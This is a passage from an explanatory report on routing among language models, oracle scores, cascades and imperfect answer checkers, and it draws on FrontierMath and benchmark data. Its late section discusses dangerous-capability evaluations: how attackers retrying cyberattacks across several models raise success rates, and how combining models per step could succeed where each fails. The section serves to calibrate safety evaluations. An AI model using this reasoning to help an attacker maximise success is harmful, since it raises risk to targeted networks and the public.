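| One model per task type | 266 | 0.72 |
| One model per task type and language | 268 | 0.79 |
| Oracle | 274 | 1 |

Choosing one model per task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions in the oracle gap, and choosing by both task type and language left only 6, five of which were programming questions. Lee had planned to consider a learned router if the oracle gap was at least 5 percentage points. The gap was 9.9 points, but Lee decided against building one because the 6 remaining questions were too few for a rerun to distinguish reliably.

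Lee instead adopted a fixed table that usually selects a cheaper model when the evidence for a more expensive one is weak. Routing with this table produced 262 correct answers for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5, the best single model, produced 245 for $7.69.

All of these results are biased upward because Lee chose the models and scored the choices on the same questions. Each task type had only 42 questions, so luck will often help decide which of the 14 models scores highest. Suppose every model had the same 83% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. Choosing the best model for each task type after seeing the results would still appear to gain about 16 questions over the best single model. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the effect in Lee's data is probably smaller. Without separate test questions, we can't tell how much of the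 21-question gain would hold on new questions.

In Lee's experiment, all the questions of each task type also come from one source. The programming questions, for instance, all come from LiveCodeBench. A model that does best on them may be better at programming, or it may suit the style of that test. It may also have seen some of the questions in training, because they date from January to April 2025, well over a year before Lee ran the models. A developer whose programming requests come from elsewhere might need a different table.

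The results of Li and colleagues suggest that broad categories matter much less. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have recovered only 22% of the oracle gap in their pool of 20 small models and 16% in their pool of large models. Lee's stricter scoring explains only part of the difference, since task type still recovered 19 of 31 questions (61%) in the first run alone. Li and colleagues also had more questions per dataset on average, which leaves less room for lucky choices, and their oracle probably gained more from luck, at least in the small-model pool. Lee's conclusion that task type explains most of the gap may be right for Lee's models and questions, but it doesn't hold for every pool.

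Routers seem to have learned much of this broad structure already. In the small-model experiment, Avengers gained 3.93 points over the best single model, while choosing the best model for each dataset would have gained 5.09. Routers can also learn some finer structure within a dataset. On KORBench, a set of logic problems, Avengers scored 61.5%, and the best of the 20 models scored 58.3%. To beat every model, Avengers must have sent different questions within the dataset to different models, although it may have done so by recognizing a few types of logic problem.

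In the data of Lu and colleagues too, a router that identified each query's broad category perfectly would still have most of the problem left to solve, because the gap to the oracle remains large within categories. On the 3,387 reading and question-answering queries in Nine-by-30k, the best router was 15.6 points below the oracle. On 128 mathematics questions, it was 6.5 points below.

### Why selection works better for solvers

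The winning solver selectors in 2015 and 2017 recovered 66% and 62% of the gap on average. Most of the 2015 collections had between 300 and 2,000 problems, and the largest had 4,021, so a shortage of training data can't be the main reason language-model routers do worse.

The features that solver selectors use probably explain much of the difference. The SAT collections that Lindauer and colleagues used in 2015 have 115 or 138 features per problem, fewer than the 384 to 1,024 numbers in the embeddings that Lu and colleagues tested. But solver features measure the problem's structure, which often affects which solver is fastest. Some solvers search systematically through a tree of possibilities and suit structured industrial problems, while others use local search and suit randomly generated ones. Researchers have no similarly reliable list of properties that make a question hard for one language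 model and easy for another. On industrial problems, however, some solver features take more than half of the total time limit to compute.

Running times also give a selector more to learn from than right-or-wrong marks do. They show how close each solver came to failing, and they are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extremely long runs account for much of the average. In the 2015 competition, the virtual best solver was between 10 and 413 times as fast as the single best solver, excluding problems that no solver finished. The choice of solver matters little when all take about the same time and a great deal when all but one time out, so a selector can do well by getting a few large differences right, especially when the score penalizes timeouts.

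A program can also often check a solver's answer quickly, for example by testing whether the proposed values satisfy a formula. If the solver doesn't finish, the selector can try another in the time that remains. A router that commits to one language model can't try a second. But second attempts can't explain most of the difference, because the simple selectors in the 2015 competition also chose a single solver and still recovered around 60% of the gap.

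The 2017 competition included three collections scored on the quality of the result instead of running time. Entrants had to choose one algorithm for each problem and couldn't run several in sequence, which makes these collections more like language-model routing. The results were mixed:

| Collection | Number of problems | Gap recovered by best entry | Gap recovered by median entry |
|---|---|---|---|
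| CSP-Minizinc-Obj-2016 (constraint problems) | 100 | 98% | −59% |
| OPENML-WEKA-2017 (choosing a machine-learning algorithm) | 105 | 22% | 0% |
| TTP-2016 (planning a route and what to carry) | 9,720 | 85% | 67% |

The 98% came from an unusually lucky random seed. The competition also used the same 100 constraint problems, solvers and features in a collection scored on running time, where the median entry recovered 59%. Scoring quality instead of running time, together with the loss of schedules, was enough to make the median entry much worse than the single best solver.

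Selection can work well without schedules or large differences in performance, as it did on TTP-2016. The virtual best choice improved on the single best algorithm by a factor of only 1.04, yet half of the entries recovered at least about two thirds of that gain. TTP-2016 has more than 90 times as many problems as either of the other two collections, which may have helped. But size wasn't enough on SAT03-16_INDU, a collection of industrial formulas, where the best entry recovered only 35% of the gap despite 2,000 problems and 483 features.

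## How much more is recovered when a system sees an answer before choosing?

A system that can check answers perfectly can recover the whole oracle gap, though it may have to run every model. Real selectors recover much less. In two 2026 studies of language-model pools, selectors that compared finished answers recovered at most about a quarter of the gap and often did worse than the best single model.

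The signals available after a system sees an answer vary greatly in quality. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. Unit tests run a program on only some inputs, so it can pass them and still fail on others. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which examines repeated sampling from one model, warns that such tests can wrongly accept or reject programs. For most other questions, a system has to rely on a model's confidence, agreement among several answers, or another language model's judgment.

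Even the length of an answer can help indicate whether it is correct. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, the median length of answers from Nemotron Nano, the smaller of the two reasoning models, was 9,924 tokens for wrong answers and 1,833 for correct ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen correct one 89% of the time.

### What a perfect checker can do

If a checker were free and never made a mistake, a system could run every model once and return any answer that passed. It would succeed whenever at least one answer was correct, so it would match the single-draw oracle exactly and recover the whole gap, including the part that comes from luck.

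Instead of running every model on every problem, the system can run the models in sequence and stop at the first answer that passes. In the worked example with ten problems and three models, running A, then B, then C this way takes 16 calls instead of 30 and still solves 9 problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) also found savings with real tests. It simulated early stopping from recorded results on competitive-programming problems, and stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success rate.

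Assuming a perfect judge can make a pool of models look much better than it is in practice. Fowler and colleagues report that selecting among models and repeated runs could cut errors by 82% compared with the best single model, if the judge is always right and costs nothing. Their oracle that commits to one model per question cuts errors by 54%.

### One model several times or several models once

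A system with a checker can also ask the same model repeatedly. If the checker is perfect and the answers are independent, asking each of K models once succeeds as often as the single-draw oracle, and the probability of failure is the product of the models' failure probabilities. Asking the model with the highest success probability on the question, again written p*, K times fails with probability (1 − p*)ᴷ.

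Each model's chance of failure is at least 1 − p*, so the product of the K chances is at least (1 − p*)ᴷ. Running the best model K times therefore succeeds at least as often as running all K models once. If three models have success probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20%, three answers from the first include a success 94% of the time, compared with 81% for one answer from each.

This comparison assumes that the system knows which model is best on that question, which is hard for routers to predict. The two specialists from the discussion of luck each succeed 90% of the time on one half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. Asking the right specialist twice succeeds 99% of the time. A system that can't tell the questions apart can make up for poor routing by asking each specialist once, which succeeds 91% of the time, whereas always asking model A twice succeeds only 59% of the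 time.

On MATH-500, mixing models had little advantage over repeated calls to Nano. Two answers from Nano included a correct one 97.54% of the time, compared with 97.70% for one answer each from Nano and the larger reasoning model. With three calls, the two approaches tied. The third model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached only 91.0% even after 30 answers. These figures use the answer key as the checker, so they are upper limits for a real system.

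A model's average success rate is a poor predictor of how much repeated tries will help. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Adding a second model helps if it does better on the problems that the first keeps failing, but often it doesn't. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing them gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have gained if their failures had been independent.

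The best use of a budget also depends on its size. On competitive-programming problems with real tests, spending the whole budget on the strongest of three models came within 0.9 points of the best allocation in hindsight, while dividing it evenly lost 2.3 points. On the mathematics problems, with a simulated checker, using only the strongest model lost about 12 points on average. The smallest budgets didn't cover even one answer from that model.

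### A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. If 20% of a model's answers to a question are correct, all of those pass, along with another 4% (0.8 × 0.05) that are wrong. Only 20/24, or 83%, of the answers that pass are correct, so more tries cannot raise the success rate on that question above 83%.

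Iyengar gives the general formula, where a is the probability that an answer is correct and passes, and s is the probability that it passes at all:

success after N answers = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The table applies it to this question and to a harder one that the model solves 2% of the time.

| Answers tried | 20% question, flawed checker | 20% question, perfect checker | 2% question, flawed checker | 2% question, perfect checker |
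|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 62% | 67% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 89% | 15% | 18% |
| 20 | 83% | 99% | 22% | 33% |
| 100 | 83% | 100% | 29% | 87% |

With five tries on the harder question, the flawed checker gives 88% of the improvement that a perfect one would. With 100 tries, it gives only 32%. By then, the system returns a wrong answer 71% of the time, compared with 5% for a single try.

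If wrong answers do harm, making more tries can be worse than stopping early. Suppose half of the questions are of each kind, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. The net benefit then peaks at nine tries, even if computation is free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same effect with real unit tests. When a faulty program that passed the tests was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models tested. When the harm was set high enough, it was best not to try at all.

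A 5% error rate for the checker can be optimistic, especially with strong models. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a stricter version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the models in a pool should therefore measure the checker's error rate again.

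Checkers can also reject correct answers, which matters most when there is no second attempt. An AI agent solved 32.5% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each. Discarding attempts that a language-model judge rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%.

### Does asking more judges help?

Extra judges help if their mistakes differ, but most judges accept many of the same wrong answers. Iyengar analyzed eight language models that judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

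Taking the majority of nine verdicts from random judges raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for correct answers and 53.4% for wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so a slightly smaller share of the accepted answers were correct. The system's measured success changed by less than half a point.

On GPQA, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 answers to choose from, this improved success by 4.8 points. The best kind of selector also differed between the tests. Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect checkers, picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, its rate was only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge verdict.

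### Choosing among answers from several models

The judge experiments chose among answers from one model. Shihab and colleagues tested five ways to choose among finished answers from their pool of eight small models:

- Raw confidence takes the answer of the model that assigns it the highest probability.
- Calibrated confidence first adjusts each model's probabilities to fit its record on other questions.
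- A logistic model uses the confidence of all eight models to make the choice.
- Plurality takes the most common answer.
- An answer-aware verifier scores the answers themselves.

The recovered fractions below are calculated from the published accuracies, with the best router from the same study for comparison.

| Selector | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | −14% | −6% | −58% | −9% |
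| Calibrated confidence | 3% | 6% | −38% | 0% |
| Logistic model | 7% | 7% | −30% | 2% |
| Plurality | −24% | −13% | −13% | −22% |
| Answer-aware verifier | 21% | −13% | −15% | 0% |
| Best router, question only | 14% | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All five selectors ran eight models per question, yet each had a lower average accuracy than the best single model on each test. The router, which ran only one model per question, did better than all of them on three of the four tests. The verifier's 21% on ARC-Challenge amounts to six more correct answers out of 300. Shihab and colleagues tested the raw-confidence and plurality results for statistical significance and found only one significant difference, a loss on GSM8K, where raw confidence gained 16 correct answers and lost 39.

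Plurality voting probably did badly because weaker models could outvote the best one. Confidence did badly partly because the models' probabilities weren't comparable, so an overconfident model's answer could be chosen too often. Calibration improved accuracy on all four tests, which supports this explanation.

Shihab and colleagues also argue that the weakest models had the most to contribute and the least reliable confidence. Their MMLU data don't fit this claim well. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the stronger models in the pool, succeeded most often where the best model failed, and Mistral-7B had the largest calibration error.

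Using fewer models sometimes helped. With a pool of the best single model and two others chosen to complement it, selecting answers by raw confidence gained 6 points on HellaSwag, or about 24% of that pool's oracle gap. The same method lost 11 points on GSM8K and took 4.7 times as long as running the best model alone.

A pool of much stronger models gave a similar result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each attempt the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified once. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, solved 76.8%, and at least one model solved 84.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the verifier, chose attempts that solved 78.2%. The recovered fraction is therefore 0.18, but the net gain is only seven problems, which chance could explain.

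A system that has seen the answers can also try to improve them. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) used a verifier's feedback to repair the two best candidates and to write a third solution with a new approach. The system then chose again, with the original winner still among the candidates. This sometimes produced a correct solution when every original candidate was wrong, so an oracle limited to the original answers is not an upper limit for systems that can write new ones.

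### When is it worth passing a question on?

Running every model is expensive, so a cascade must decide after each answer whether to call another. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two models. The system should pass a question on if:

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

Here c is the gain in accuracy that would justify the cost of the second call. Delegation value in safety monitoring measures a similar difference. Many cascades instead send the second model the questions on which the first is least confident, and the table shows how this can go wrong.

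| Question | First model's chance | Second model's chance | Gain from passing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Y | 70% | 95% | +25 points |

If the system can make only one extra call, it should make that call on Y. A rule based only on the first model's uncertainty would choose X instead, which would lower the system's expected accuracy.

The first model's confidence is enough if ranking questions by it gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two models. This happens when the second model is equally likely to be right on every question, for example. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the simple rule can fail:

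- The second model is a specialist, so it may be worse than the first outside its specialty.
- Some labels are essentially random, so neither model can predict them and the extra call achieves nothing.
- The questions differ from the training data, so the first model's confidence is no longer reliable.

The better rule is hard to apply because the system has to estimate the second model's chance of success without running it. In these three situations, Jitkrittum and colleagues got significantly better results by training a small extra model to predict when passing a question to the second model would help. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) also bases the decision on estimates of both models' confidence.

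*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) extends the theory to longer sequences of models. At each step, the system compares stopping now with every possible continuation, scoring each option by its expected quality minus a penalty for cost. A model that is unlikely to help can still be worth running if it leads to one that is likely to help.

They prove that a simple confidence threshold is equivalent to this strategy only under restrictive conditions. Each model's estimated cost must be the same for every question, and so must the estimated quality of models that haven't yet run. The estimated quality of a sequence must also equal that of its last model, even if an earlier model gave a better answer. A router is better than a cascade if seeing an answer adds little information beyond the question. Their method, cascade routing, can start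 with any model and then choose any other.

The table shows average performance over a range of budgets in three of their experiments. The baseline is a random mixture of models.

| Method | SWE-Bench, ten models | Mathematics and coding | Multiple choice, Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 40.5 | 45.2 | 74.3 |
| Router | 40.5 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Threshold cascade | 38.5 | 47.0 | 74.8 |
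| Improved cascade | 53.2 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Cascade routing | 54.1 | 58.2 | 75.5 |

The benefit depended on which signal was good. On SWE-Bench, the systems could see the results of the benchmark's own tests, which act as a perfect checker. Cascade routing gained almost 14 points over the random mixture there, but a deployed system wouldn't have those tests. The threshold cascade did badly even with them, because with a pass-or-fail signal it could only accept any answer or keep calling models until one passed.

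In the mathematics and coding experiment, the router knew which test each question came from and could choose between specialist models. Seeing answers before choosing gave no further improvement. In the multiple-choice experiment, the system had only noisy confidence estimates, and it beat the random mixture by 1.2 points.

### Trying again or switching models

A cascade that has rejected an answer can ask the same model again or switch to another. *Resample or Reroute?* (Chen, 2026) compared these options on 152 programming problems, using ten programs per problem from each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. When the smaller model's program failed the basic tests, switching to the larger model was better than asking the smaller one again. The advantage averaged 2.9 points over all runs, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 5.2.

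Chen also tested two learned rules for deciding whether to switch models or repeat the same one, based on features of the first program such as its length and structure. The larger model wrote the first program, and the second call went either to the smaller model or back to the larger one. Neither rule did better than always switching.

Mistakes by the basic tests limited what any such rule could do. The larger model's programs passed these tests 1,240 times out of 1,520, but 198 of those (16%) failed a stricter set. A cascade that stopped at the first program that passed would have returned all 198. Calling the smaller model in just those cases would have raised overall success by 2.6 points, but the basic tests could not distinguish them from the other passes.

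## What does a claim that reports the best of several models per task show?

Reporting the best of several models per task shows that at least one model succeeded at least once on every task counted as solved. It doesn't show that a user could have found those successes without the answer key, which depends on whether the user can recognize a success and has the means to keep trying. A company that uses a router for ordinary questions will probably get little of the pool's advantage over a single model, while an attacker who can test each result immediately might get most of it.

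### The 54% and the 82%

The full title of Fowler and colleagues' paper ends with "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance". That figure comes from an oracle with ten runs from each of 21 models and a perfect, free judge, which makes 82% fewer errors than the best model on each of 16 benchmarks. An oracle that commits to one model per question makes 54% fewer errors than the same baseline.

Both percentages are averages of 16 separate reductions, one per benchmark. Calculating the reduction from the average accuracies gives smaller figures. For the committing oracle:

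errors removed = (88.8 − 82.4) / (100 − 82.4) = 36%

| System | Average accuracy | Errors removed, average of 16 reductions | Errors removed, from average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each benchmark | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle that commits to one model | 88.8% | 54% | 36% |
| Perfect judge, one run per model | 91.7% | 66% | 53% |
| Perfect judge, ten runs per model | 95.2% | 82% | 73% |

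The two methods differ most when a benchmark is nearly solved. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the committing oracle raised accuracy from 98.8% to 99.5%, which removed 57% of the errors. On BigCodeBench, it raised accuracy by 13.3 points but removed only 21% of the errors. The 54% is therefore the reduction on a typical benchmark, while the 36% is the reduction in all errors, with each benchmark weighted equally.

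Neither method is wrong, and averaging over benchmarks doesn't always give the larger figure. Fowler and colleagues also report that an oracle could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost, again as an average over benchmarks. The saving would be 90% if calculated from the average costs. The choice of benchmarks also has some effect, because five of the 16 are versions of HumanEval-X, a set of coding problems, in different programming languages. Counting them as one benchmark would lower the 54% to 48%.

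The best single models already achieve 87% of the accuracy of the oracle with ten runs and a perfect judge (82.4 / 95.2), so the 82% in the title doesn't mean that benchmarks miss 82% of performance in the ordinary sense. In their ICLR abstract, Fowler and colleagues call the 54% an "average accuracy improvement" and explain in brackets that they mean a reduction in the error rate. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points, or about 8%.

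By the paper's own figures, the 82% was not achieved at matched cost, though the abstract also describes the comparisons that way. Running all 21 models ten times cost an average of $9.34 per question, excluding any cost of judging, which is 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. With one run per model, the cost was $0.93 and accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Fowler and colleagues expect that a system that stopped at the first correct answer would cost much less, but they didn't test one.

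Their baseline makes the gap look smaller, however, because it is the best model on each benchmark, chosen from the results. The best model over all 16 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 69%, and the committing oracle leads it by about 20 points instead of 6.4. Choosing one model per benchmark would account for roughly two thirds of those 20 points, a much larger share than in the small-model pool of Li and colleagues. Someone with varied work who always uses the same model might therefore gain a good deal from a short list of which model to use for each kind of task.

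All eleven authors list the company Martian as an affiliation, and for nine it is the only one. AIwire (2023) describes a model router as Martian's first product and names Shriyash Upadhyay, the paper's last author, as a co-founder. The company has an obvious interest in showing that model selection is valuable. The paper does correct the oracle for lucky runs, which lowers its result, and states the perfect-judge assumption openly. But it also says the gains are "achievable today with existing models and straightforward inference-time strategies", although it tests no router or imperfect judge. In the conclusion, which is more cautious, the authors say that their frontier isn't a deployment strategy and leave practical routing to future work.

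### What a router might deliver

Suppose a router recovered 10% to 20% of the 6.4-point gap. The table shows what its users would get.

| Recovered fraction | Accuracy | Errors removed | Extra correct answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 4% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 83.7% | 7% | 13 |
| 1 (oracle) | 88.8% | 36% | 64 |

This is an illustration, since nobody has published a router's results on this pool. The range may be too high, because the best routers tested by Shihab and colleagues and by Li and colleagues recovered at most 14.4% of the gap against a similar baseline.

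Gains of this size are also hard to measure. If the router and the best single model differed in correctness on 10% of questions, a developer would need about 2,300 test questions to distinguish a gain of 1.3 points from chance. A prospective customer could get more relevant evidence from their own requests. Martian's *Benchmarking The Router* describes a tool that runs the company's router in the background while the customer's current model keeps answering, then compares the two. This measures the gain the router actually achieves, if the customer can reliably judge the answers.

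Real workloads might offer more to gain than a single benchmark does. Fowler and colleagues simulated ten models and found that the oracle's lead over the best single model grew as the questions covered a wider range of topics. But they drew each model's aptitude for each of 30 topics separately, which built in specialization. The simulation therefore shows how the gap would grow if models had such specialties, but not how specialized real models are or whether a router could recognize the topics.

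### Problems that any model has ever solved

Epoch AI made a more modest claim. It counted 57% of FrontierMath problems as solved by at least one model, but advised users to go by the 29% from the best single run. The 57% combines 127 runs, including 32 of GPT-5, 20 of o4-mini and 16 of ChatGPT Agent. Guessing has almost no effect on it, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

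Much of the difference between 29% and 57% comes from running one model repeatedly. GPT-5 averaged 29% per run, but over 32 runs it solved 46% of the problems at least once. The other 95 runs raised the total by 11 points, to 57%. Those 95 runs alone would have reached almost the same total, because GPT-5 solved only one problem that they missed.

Epoch AI sorted the 127 runs into six groups. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 had solutions from at least two groups. ChatGPT Agent alone solved 14 of the other 25, and it was the only system in the count that could search the web. Adding a search tool might therefore have helped a user solve more of these problems than adding another model would.

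More runs brought smaller and smaller gains. Going from one run of GPT-5 to two added 5.4 points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none of them.

The pattern was similar on 48 harder, research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, the best model, solved six problems in each of two runs. Together, the two runs solved eight of the nine problems that any model had ever solved.

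These counts also depend on the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the full dataset. The 57% comes from the older version, so it isn't directly comparable with newer scores. When Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the models of the time probably couldn't solve 20% of the problems, it assumed that at most 10% of the problems contained errors. Errors may have made some of that 20% look harder than they were.

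### A search that finds more answers than it can choose

The only selection rule available to compare with the FrontierMath count is using one run of the best model. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* provides a selection rule for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few demonstrations and apply it to a new case.

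Sakana AI's system makes up to 250 calls per puzzle to three models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In each call, a model writes a new program or improves an earlier one, and the system scores the program by how many demonstrations it reproduces. As the search goes on, the system more often calls the models that are doing best on that puzzle. The table shows the results on 120 puzzles.

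| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, repeated attempts, any correct | 23% |
| o4-mini with the search method, any correct | 27.5% |
| Three models with the search method, any correct | over 30% |
| Three models with the search method, two answers chosen by a simple rule | 19.2% |

The simple rule prefers programs that reproduced more demonstrations and appeared later in the search. It failed to select a correct program for more than a third of the puzzles where the search had found one, even though the system could partly check each program against the demonstrations. Sakana AI calls the selection step tentative and names better selection as future work, so a better rule might miss fewer.

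The announcement doesn't give a two-answer score for o4-mini with the same search, so the results don't show whether using three models still helps once the system has to choose its answers. VentureBeat reported in its headline that such teams outperform individual models by 30%. The increase from 23% to just over 30% is about that large in relative terms, but those scores count a task as solved if any attempt is correct, and more than half of the increase came from using the search method with o4-mini alone.

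The 30% also differs from an oracle's score over separate models, because the models could build on each other's work. On one puzzle that no single model had solved, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and the other two models used it to reach a correct one. The best result from separate runs can therefore understate what a group of models can do together.

### Three readings of one score

People read a score that takes the best of several models' results on each task as a measure of what the models can solve between them, what a deployable system achieves, or what a determined user could obtain. For FrontierMath in October 2025, these three figures were quite different.

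The pool contained solutions to 57% of the problems. That reading suits a forecast better than a multiple-choice test, where models can guess the right answer. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that an oracle over four models scored 27.8 points above the best single model on GPQA with a budget of 4,096 tokens, and concludes that the models solve largely different questions. But if four models with no knowledge of the subject guessed independently on four-option questions, each would average 25% and the oracle would average 68%, a gap of 43 points. Real models guess on only some questions, but guessing could still account for part of the 27.8 points.

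A deployable system has to return an answer without seeing the answer key. On FrontierMath, the only measured score for such a system was 29%, from one run of the best model. A router or a vote among several runs might have done better, but the any-model count doesn't show by how much. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), choosing the best combination of model and prompting method for each benchmark raised the overall score from 77.6% to 79.6%. The paper treats this two-point gain as an upper limit and warns against relying on the part that came from a test with unstable results. It also says that a deployed router would need estimates of its own uncertainty and would add delay and overhead.

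What a determined user could obtain depends partly on whether they can recognize a correct answer. Someone who could do so would have solved 46% of the problems with 32 answers from GPT-5, while someone with the same answers but no way to check them might have done little better than 29%. An evaluator describing this user has to specify the number of attempts, the models available and the method of checking.

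### When the per-task best is the right figure

Dangerous-capability assessments are mostly about determined users. A model's average score alone may not show what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker may need to succeed only once. If the goal is software that breaks into a system, the attacker can run each attempt on a test system and tell almost perfectly whether it works. They can also use several companies' models and keep whichever result works.

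Counting the best result per task across several models can give a much higher score than the best single model achieves. Turing tested six model configurations on its own benchmark of 200 cybersecurity tasks, with three runs per task. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 31.5%. All six failed on 72 tasks, and the other 128, or 64%, were each solved by at least one configuration. The 31.5% is the better estimate for a customer who will run the best configuration once, while 64% is closer for someone who can run all six repeatedly and recognize a success.

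The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models attempt cyberattacks on small company networks. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the harder of two such tests in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once to 83%. Because the test was run only ten times, though, the 95% interval for the success rate per attempt runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of success within five attempts anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

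The per-task best can even understate what the models can do together. Suppose an attack has two steps, and model A always completes the first but never the second, while model B does the reverse. Neither model ever completes the attack, so the per-task best is zero, but an attacker who uses A for the first step and B for the second succeeds every time. Fowler and colleagues kept the same model throughout each task in their tests of AI agents, and they note as a limitation that switching between steps could give larger gains.

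A low per-task best is also more reassuring than a low average, because when several models fail in many runs, a bad prompt or an unlucky attempt is a less likely explanation. But the test must still be able to detect the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and measuring how often the procedure reveals it.

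One objection to reporting the per-task best is that users may be unable to tell which answer is correct. A novice who asks five models for a laboratory procedure may receive one correct answer and four wrong ones that look just as convincing. Finding the correct one could require months of work, expensive materials or expertise that the novice lacks. The relevant score for this novice is how often the answer they choose is correct, which could be close to the score for a single run. As with the imperfect checkers discussed earlier, extra answers may add more convincing mistakes than successes.

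AISI's test networks had no defences, and the models started with access to them. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the staff or lose the attacker their access. Later attempts would then be less likely to succeed or might never happen, so the 83% would be too high.

The figure also rises as evaluators add models and runs, even if no model has improved. An assessment that counted any success in 5 runs last year and in 50 this year could report an increase due entirely to the extra runs. The grading errors discussed earlier also add up, since each extra attempt is another chance for the scorer to mark a failure as a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a high success rate is not evidence of a capability if the procedure would produce it just as often without that capability.

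An any-model figure is also a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, because that decision depends partly on how much the model adds to people's existing capabilities. On FrontierMath, all the other runs together solved 164 problems, and GPT-5's runs added one more. If those problems had been dangerous tasks, GPT-5 would have made almost nothing newly possible, although it might have made many tasks cheaper or more reliable. A developer needs the any-model figure with and without its own model, as well as that model's success rate per run.

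Current guidance mostly supports matching the test to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that threat models specify the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and distinguish novices from advanced hacking groups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that efforts to bring out a model's abilities should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse it. The policy's examples include systems with several AI agents.

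The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the EU's code of practice for AI developers as saying that evaluations should match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These can require different scores from the same test. The Institute also notes that developers report some weapons-related results as pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@5 is sensible for an expert who can tell which attempt worked, but it probably overstates what a novice could do.

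The per-task best is the right figure when the attacker can easily check success and retry, and it should come with a realistic limit on attempts. When checking is hard, evaluators should have people with the attacker's level of skill choose among the models' answers, and score those choices. When it is unclear which case applies, reporting both figures would show how much the conclusion depends on the attacker's ability to choose.

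### What the claim should report

To interpret a per-task best score, a reader needs to know the best single model's score, the number of runs per task, the selection rule, the cost of using that rule, and the results on tasks not used to choose the rule.

A paper that covers several benchmarks should report two scores for the best single model, one using the same model on every benchmark and one using the best model for each, because the size of the oracle's advantage depends heavily on which score it is compared with.

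The number of runs matters because a single run per model can overstate or understate the oracle's score. In the three-model pool of *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, the single-draw oracle scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which run the evaluator kept. Evaluators with few runs should also correct the oracle's score for the upward bias described earlier.

The selection rule should specify what information the selector uses, and above all whether that includes the answer key. The selector's cost should include every model it calls, any judging, and the human time needed to check results.

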